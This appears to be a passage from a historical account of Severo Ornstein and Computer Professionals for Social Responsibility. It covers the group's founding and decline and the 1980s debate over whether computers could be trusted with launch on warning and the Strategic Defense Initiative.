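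Ornstein called himself "the founder" in 1990, but Finn and DuPont call him a co-founder, which fits the number of people involved. Brian Cantwell Smith was CPSR's first president and circulated its first general statement. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at PARC, directed the Palo Alto chapter with John Larson. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, was writing about the group's aims by 1982 and later became president. Gould wrote about CPSR's early difficulties in 1983, and over the next few years she and Ornstein tried to stabilize its finances.

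### Technical experts or political opponents

Suchman often led CPSR's internal discussions about what sort of objection the group should make. It could oppose the militarisation of computing on moral and political grounds, or confine itself to arguing that the systems would not work. Smith strongly favoured technical arguments, especially about the limits of what computers can do.

His preference made sense because a computer scientist clearly had more authority than Ornstein's shoe salesman on software, but not on the morality of the arms race. People who disagreed about politics could also agree that a program was unreliable. But a purely technical objection gives nobody a reason to oppose a weapon that works, or one whose problems engineers later fix.

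In practice the early members used both kinds of argument. In their general statement of 1982, which they had debated at length, they deplored the use of their skills for weapons that "contribute less to our security than to our common peril". This political judgement required no knowledge of computers. In an advertisement for the *San Jose Mercury News*, they warned that a computer fault, a human mistake or both together might start a nuclear war by accident. Suchman and Larson proposed a compromise in the first newsletter. Members could discuss the morality of weapons technology at local meetings, but in public they would comment specifically on the role of computers in nuclear weapons and strategy.

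Ornstein, Smith and Suchman combined the two approaches in a 1984 article on the Strategic Computing Initiative. They argued that any computer system may act inappropriately in a situation its designers did not foresee, and that nobody should therefore rely on one for decisions that could end in catastrophe. The claim about unforeseen situations is technical, but their conclusion also depends on a moral judgment about how much risk of catastrophe to accept.

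Finn and DuPont think that relying on expertise led CPSR towards technocracy, and that arguments about reliability became less persuasive after the Cold War ended. Relying on expertise did have practical benefits in the meantime, because CPSR could work with experts who did not share all of its objections to nuclear weapons research.

The AI researcher John McCarthy used "social responsibility" in a quite different sense. *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1984), a private draft he wrote, proposed an organisation of that name to promote useful applications of computers. His first example was a database with enough personal detail, perhaps including fingerprints, to expose people with fake medical and legal degrees. He did not mention the existing organisation of the same name.

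### Ornstein as chairman

Ornstein was CPSR's first chairman. In March 1990 he told O'Neill that he had held the post "for quite a few years", without giving dates, and was by then only on an advisory board.

The work upset Ornstein's retirement plans. He and Gould had sold their house and intended to live in Europe, but they stayed because there was nobody else to keep CPSR going. They looked for a new house, found none they liked and built one.

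CPSR opened offices in Palo Alto in early 1983 and began publishing its newsletter. As a non-profit, it limited itself mainly to education, and its guidelines ruled out introducing or lobbying for specific legislation. Chapters formed first in cities where people had strong connections to the Palo Alto group, and then across the country. They chose their own projects, although Palo Alto set the national agenda in the early years. Keeping everyone on one subject was difficult from the start. In 1983 Peter Hubbard, a member in San Jose, saw the organisation drifting away from the nuclear issue and asked the newsletter's editors to define its focus.

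The founders had copied the chapter system from the physicians, and in 2015 Ornstein told the Computer History Museum that this may have been a mistake. Doctors live everywhere, but the computer professionals he had in mind were concentrated around Palo Alto, Boston and perhaps a couple of other places, and he wondered who would join in Montana. He may have been a little hard on the idea, since CPSR had 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members at its peak in 1988–89, though Finn and DuPont also describe the structure as unwieldy.

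CPSR hired Gary Chapman, a former Green Beret who had fought in Vietnam, as its executive director. Chapman shared Ornstein's old complaint about military funding of computer research, and wanted the government to move that money to a civilian body such as the National Science Foundation. Chapman recalled that CPSR's work on civil liberties began by accident in the mid-1980s, when he and Ornstein wanted more variety in the newsletter and were receiving good articles on the subject.

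In the 1990 interview Ornstein sounded satisfied with the organisation. He said it functioned on its own and ran on almost a third of a million dollars a year, some from foundations and a lot from individuals. The officers who had taken over were much more worried. Eric Roberts, then CPSR's secretary, said that in 1989 it had faced its most serious financial crisis since its founding. The early foundation grants had run out, and when Chapman left after six years, CPSR could not afford to replace him at once. By 1991 membership had fallen to 2,100. Looking back in 2015, Ornstein thought that the fall of the Berlin Wall had undone CPSR, because the danger no longer seemed immediate.

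In 1991 CPSR gave Ornstein and Gould its Norbert Wiener Award for Social and Professional Responsibility, named after the MIT mathematician. By then CPSR had turned increasingly to privacy and other civil liberties online, helped by a $275,000 donation arranged by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group that campaigned on those issues. Schuler announced CPSR's dissolution on 7 May 2013.

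## The dispute over trusting computers in nuclear war

Ornstein's message of October 1981 was about politicians who might blunder into war. Within three years he was also making a case about the role of machines in launch on warning, the firing of nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. A country that waits may lose its missiles in their silos. But if it fires and the report is false, it has started the war.

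Two American programmes made the question more urgent. In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), research into shooting down Soviet missiles in flight. That autumn DARPA, formerly ARPA, published its plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative, which would spend $600 million over five years on AI and advanced hardware for military use. CPSR called SDI "an armed early warning system", according to a speakers' packet that Finn and DuPont quote. The group treated launch on warning and missile defence as one problem because in both, a computer's report of an attack could set off weapons before anyone had much time to question it.

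### Ornstein's argument

Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman assessed DARPA's plan in the *Communications of the ACM* in February 1985, and the magazine Computers and People (1985) reprinted the article. They did not object to AI research, or to military projects as such. They first argued that weapons had become more powerful, planners were further from the action, and battles moved faster, so a mistake could do more damage, and do it before anyone could correct it. For defence against nuclear missiles, DARPA itself expected that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems".

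The three authors took this as evidence that DARPA meant computers to control strategic weapons. But in this passage DARPA used a future missile defence as an extreme example of what worried commanders about autonomous systems. It did not propose there that a computer should launch nuclear missiles.

The next premise was that any computer system, with or without AI, responds properly only to a limited range of situations. Someone who gives a friend directions doesn't mention fallen trees or flat tyres, because the friend will know what to do about them. Nobody can predict which everyday knowledge will matter, so the authors doubted that anyone could write it all down for a machine. The AI of the time relied on expert systems, which applied rules collected from specialists and had less common sense than a small child.

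This example is dated, because a driver can now get advice about a fallen tree from a language model that has no rule for fallen trees. But nobody has records of a real nuclear attack with which to train or test such a system.

In his memoir, Ornstein put more weight on complexity, writing that the need for speed forced people to rely on "extremely complex and therefore untrustworthy computer systems". *Star Wars*, a book chapter on the professional responsibility of computer scientists, quotes an April 1985 report in *Science* that SDI might need 100 million lines of error-free code. Edward Wegman, who headed mathematical sciences at the Office of Naval Research, told *Science* he did not want a few bad lines to set off a nuclear weapon by mistake.

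Ornstein remembered similar doubts about SAGE, the air-defence system of the 1950s. He told the Computer History Museum that its prototype program had about 100,000 instructions, and that people found it almost inconceivable that anything so large could work. SDI's software would be roughly a thousand times longer. But SAGE's programmers did get theirs running, so disbelief at a program's size is weak evidence that it will fail.

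The last premise was that nobody could test the system under a real attack. This argument came less from the 1985 article than from CPSR's speakers, who also warned that an unexpected form of attack might defeat the system the first time it was used. The group concluded that launch on warning and a computer-run missile defence were both unsafe.

Ornstein and his co-authors thought there might be no way to decide reliably in such conditions, "with computers or with humans", and they called the problem a political one. The physicist Ashton Carter, who did not oppose military technology and later became US Secretary of Defense, described a similar limit. Carter (1985) wrote that some uncertainty about nuclear war would always remain, however good the equipment and the training, because such a war has no precedent. Ornstein and other CPSR members took the argument further in the book *Computers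 in Battle: Will They Work?* (1987).

### The case for the two programmes

DARPA started from much the same facts. Its *Strategic Computing* (1983) argued that existing computers were too inflexible for unpredictable battles, while people could not cope with the volume of data. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt. The Army would get self-driving vehicles, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to help overloaded aircrew, and the Navy a battle management system.

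The naval system was supposed to forecast events, compare possible actions and explain its reasons. These explanations are DARPA's best answer to Ornstein, because an officer who can see the reasons for a recommendation can reject it. Pentagon officials made the same argument to Congress in 1984. They described people and computers as "collaborators" in controlling weapons, according to a news report by Schwartz, while raising the programme's yearly funds from $50 million to $95 million. The answer works only when there is time to read the explanation, and the planners themselves had said that missile defence would allow very little.

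The military applications were there partly to sell the programme. Robert Kahn, Ornstein's former colleague at BBN, was its intellectual leader. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* says that Washington would not have backed the programme Kahn envisioned, so DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, helped centre the proposal on three military systems. Many computer scientists, some of them at PARC, supported the plan for the research it would fund. But Congress was paying for the military systems, so it was fair of Ornstein to judge the plan by them.

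John McCarthy of Stanford was SDI's most combative defender among computer scientists. In a letter of August 1985, McCarthy (1985) concluded from thirty years in the field that SDI's opponents had "no basis in computer science for predicting its failure". A month earlier, in *Computing for SDI*, a draft that replied to CPSR by name, McCarthy (1985) wrote that no law of computer science prevented even the most complex programs from being verified. He was right that the critics had no proof of impossibility, but they didn't need one to argue that a country should have positive grounds for trusting such a system before staking its survival on it.

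The draft also responded to David Parnas, a software specialist who had advised on many US defence projects. Parnas sat on the SDI office's panel on computing for battle management until he resigned on 28 June 1985. With his resignation letter he sent eight short essays on why the software would not be trustworthy, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. Finn and DuPont quote his complaint that the money was "dazzling everyone" at the panel's first meetings, and that several speakers could not hide their delight at an unlimited set of technical problems.

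The remaining members, known as the Eastport group, reported to the SDI office later that year. They thought the software was feasible if the system's architects designed for it from the start. They criticised schemes that depended on tight central co-ordination and favoured a decentralised defence, whose parts would tolerate errors and keep working when others failed.

### Fault tolerance and design errors

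Does tolerance of faults protect against mistakes in the design? A small calculation shows the difficulty. Let three computers run the same program, with the majority deciding. Each has a probability p of breaking down during an attack, independently of the others, and the majority is lost only if at least two break down. Let q be the probability that the attack triggers an error in the program itself. All three copies then make the same mistake, and the vote is unanimous. For small values, the chance that the group fails is about

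3p² + q

If p and q are both one in a thousand, the extra computers cut the risk from broken hardware to three in a million but leave the risk from the program at one in a thousand.

The Space Shuttle had this kind of protection. Four of its computers were exact copies, so three could outvote one with a hardware fault, an expert told the Los Angeles Times after the loss of Challenger in January 1986 (*Some Experts See Blow to ‘Star Wars’ Credibility*).

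Eastport's proposal went further than voting by having each group of satellites fight largely on its own, so that an error in one group would be less likely to spread and engineers could test the smaller parts separately. This answers the complaint about complexity well, but it is weaker against a shared design error, since the groups would probably run the same software, with the same assumptions about how a Soviet missile looks and behaves. Separate teams could write different programs, but if they worked from one specification, any tactic missing from it would be missing from every program.

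A deliberate attack makes this worse because an enemy who finds a weakness will exploit it everywhere at once, while random faults affect scattered machines.

Ornstein's Pluribus could tolerate pauses and lost messages because the ARPANET's host computers would resend them. A missile defence has to do most of its work in minutes, during an attack that won't be repeated if the system fails.

### Simulation in place of battle

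McCarthy responded that engineers can test the system by simulating battles "even more complex and more stressing than a real attack". He had a point, because a simulator can run thousands of attacks and overload the system in ways no enemy could, while a real war would test it only once. Both superpowers also relied on nuclear missiles that they had never fired in a nuclear war.

Suppose you want 95 per cent confidence that the system fails in fewer than one attack in a thousand. If n independent trials all succeed, the condition is

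(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires about 3,000 trials without a failure. A simulator could supply them in a reasonable time. But the calculation holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the attacks that might really come, and the people who write the simulation choose the sample. They can make it harder than reality and still leave out what the enemy does.

Ornstein's experience at BBN offers some support to each side, although he doesn't draw this comparison in the 1985 article. Ben Barker exposed the IMP's synchronizer fault by putting the suspect circuit under unnatural stress, which is McCarthy's method. But that fault didn't depend on an opponent, and Barker looked for it only because the machine had already been failing.

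Verification has the same problem. A proof can show that a program does what its specification requires, but not that the specification matches the real world. Ornstein and his co-authors list a false alarm caused by a moonrise. A program could meet its specification and still raise that alarm if the specification didn't account for the moon.

The argument quickly spread beyond CPSR. The second issue of RISKS Forum (1985), a mailing list on the dangers of computer systems, carried contributions from McCarthy and Parnas on 28 August. By December, Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985) was telling general readers that reliable software for missile defence might be impossible.

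### False alarms and human checks

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, had serious false alarms in November 1979 and June 1980. In the first, according to an article in Computers and People, an operator mounted a training tape on the wrong tape drive, and the warning system responded to a simulated attack as if it were real. In the second, a failing chip began to put numbers into a message about how many missiles were coming over the horizon. The article cites Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater's October 1980 report to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

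The designers of the warning systems had made them oversensitive because missing an attack seemed worse than raising a false alarm. Staff handled most false alarms routinely, but several set off the early stages of a full alert. Each time, people looked at the other evidence, decided that no attack was under way and stopped the alert.

A defender of the system can reasonably say that it worked. The tape incident also began with a human mistake, so people helped cause the problem as well as correct it. Ornstein and his co-authors accepted that human judgement had succeeded every time, but pointed out that there had "always been enough time" for it.

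How much comfort is a good record? If each serious alarm has a chance c of getting past the human checks, the chance that at least one of n alarms does so is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

If each alarm had a one in a hundred chance of leading to disaster, thirty alarms would give a 26 per cent chance of disaster. These figures are only illustrative, but because the risk builds up over many alarms, the chance per alarm has to be extremely small. Launch on warning raises that chance, because officers must finish checking the alarm early enough to fire before the warheads arrive.

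The best time for a missile defence system to destroy a missile is the boost phase, while its engines are burning and before it releases its warheads. In April 1984 Cooper, Reagan's science adviser George Keyworth and the head of SDI, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, told senators that acting that early might require a decision too fast for the White House, perhaps one made by a computer. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the President. Keyworth had not. When Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the President made a mistake, Cooper suggested that technology might make such a mistake impossible. Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him he didn't want Cooper running the programme.

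Ornstein, Smith and Suchman took Cooper's remark as proof of unrealistic confidence at the top of DARPA. They were right about the remark, but launch on warning and missile defense carry different risks. A false alarm under launch on warning could kill millions of people directly. A defensive laser that fired at nothing would start a war only if the other side took it for the beginning of an attack, which was Biden's worry. CPSR's habit of treating the two systems together made this difference easy to overlook.

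Governments have since moved towards Ornstein's position on nuclear weapons themselves. In November 2024 Biden, by then President, agreed with China's leader Xi Jinping that humans should keep control over the decision to use them.

### A defence that need not be perfect

Reagan had spoken of making nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", a goal that left almost no room for error. If the Soviet Union launched 10,000 warheads and the defence stopped 90 per cent, 1,000 would still arrive. Critics added that the Soviets could build more missiles, while supporters cited a Los Alamos estimate that costs favoured the defence by three to one.

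Supporters also had a stronger case for a more modest goal, which was to deter an attack. An attacker who wants to destroy American missiles in their silos must be confident of hitting nearly all of them, or the survivors will be used to retaliate. A defence that stops even half the warheads, with no way to predict which half, ruins that confidence. It can therefore deter an attack even if it cannot protect a city and its software contains mistakes.

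This argument assumes that the defence fails a little at a time. A system that stops 90 per cent of warheads on average might stop nine in ten in every attack, or it might stop all of them in nine attacks out of ten and none in the tenth. Design errors tend to produce the second kind of failure. Such a system would still have some deterrent value, because the attacker could not count on it failing, but the defender could never rely on it. The argument also does not address a defence that fires when there is no attack.

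Ornstein replied in Metro Silicon Valley (1997) that SDI was "a rat hole", and that a military which thought it had a technological edge might be more aggressive in a confrontation. If so, an unreliable shield could be more dangerous than none, because leaders would take risks while relying on protection they did not have. He offered no evidence that they would, and their overconfidence might equally make an enemy more careful.

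### What the campaign achieved

In his memoir, Ornstein writes that he likes to think CPSR helped limit SDI, but that cost and repeated experimental failures "have proved far more effective than our meager efforts". He does claim that public debates, many arranged by CPSR, brought the issue to national prominence.

Jonathan Jacky believes that his June 1985 article for *The Atlantic* was the first in a popular publication to explain that software would be a serious problem for SDI. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, he recalls that four prominent computer scientists debated the subject at MIT later that year, and that *The New York Times* was among the papers that covered it. CPSR published Jacky's own report on the debate in its newsletter and also circulated Parnas's essays. Within about six months, software had gone from a concern among specialists to a standard objection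 to SDI.

Doubts about the technology could damage the public argument for SDI, which William Schneider, a political analyst, described to the Los Angeles Times in 1986 as "entirely technological".

Many scientists outside CPSR also opposed SDI. In 1985 the Union of Concerned Scientists spent $90,000 on a campaign that included television advertisements, and signed up about 1,000 scientists against SDI. Physics Today counted 54 Nobel laureates among them. The particular contribution of Ornstein's group was its knowledge of software.

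Finn and DuPont rate CPSR more highly than Ornstein does. They call its impact significant and think it stood out from other anti-war groups because it questioned whether the computers were reliable. Their evidence is mostly about its standing in the profession, including a trade magazine's praise in 1984 for its interest and rapid growth. They do not show that it changed a budget or a design. SDI's funding record fits Ornstein's modest view. The programme cost $22 billion over eight years, while estimates for a working system ran from $400 billion to $800 billion. In early 1987 Physics Today's *SDI* described a programme losing momentum over what was "affordable and possible". Doubts about the software concern what was "possible", but the magazine also credited SDI with helping to bring the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to the negotiating table, so even a doubtful system had some political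 value.

CPSR had less effect on the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland (2002) calls the initiative's end a "disappearance" and explains it largely by budgets, changing priorities and a newer government effort in supercomputing.

Ornstein expected missile defence to outlast its critics because it appealed to legislators who wanted technical solutions and paid its contractors well. As he was finishing the memoir in 2002, President George W. Bush was pressing ahead with a new system. In January 2025, President Trump ordered plans for another, with interceptors in space that could hit missiles in the boost phase.
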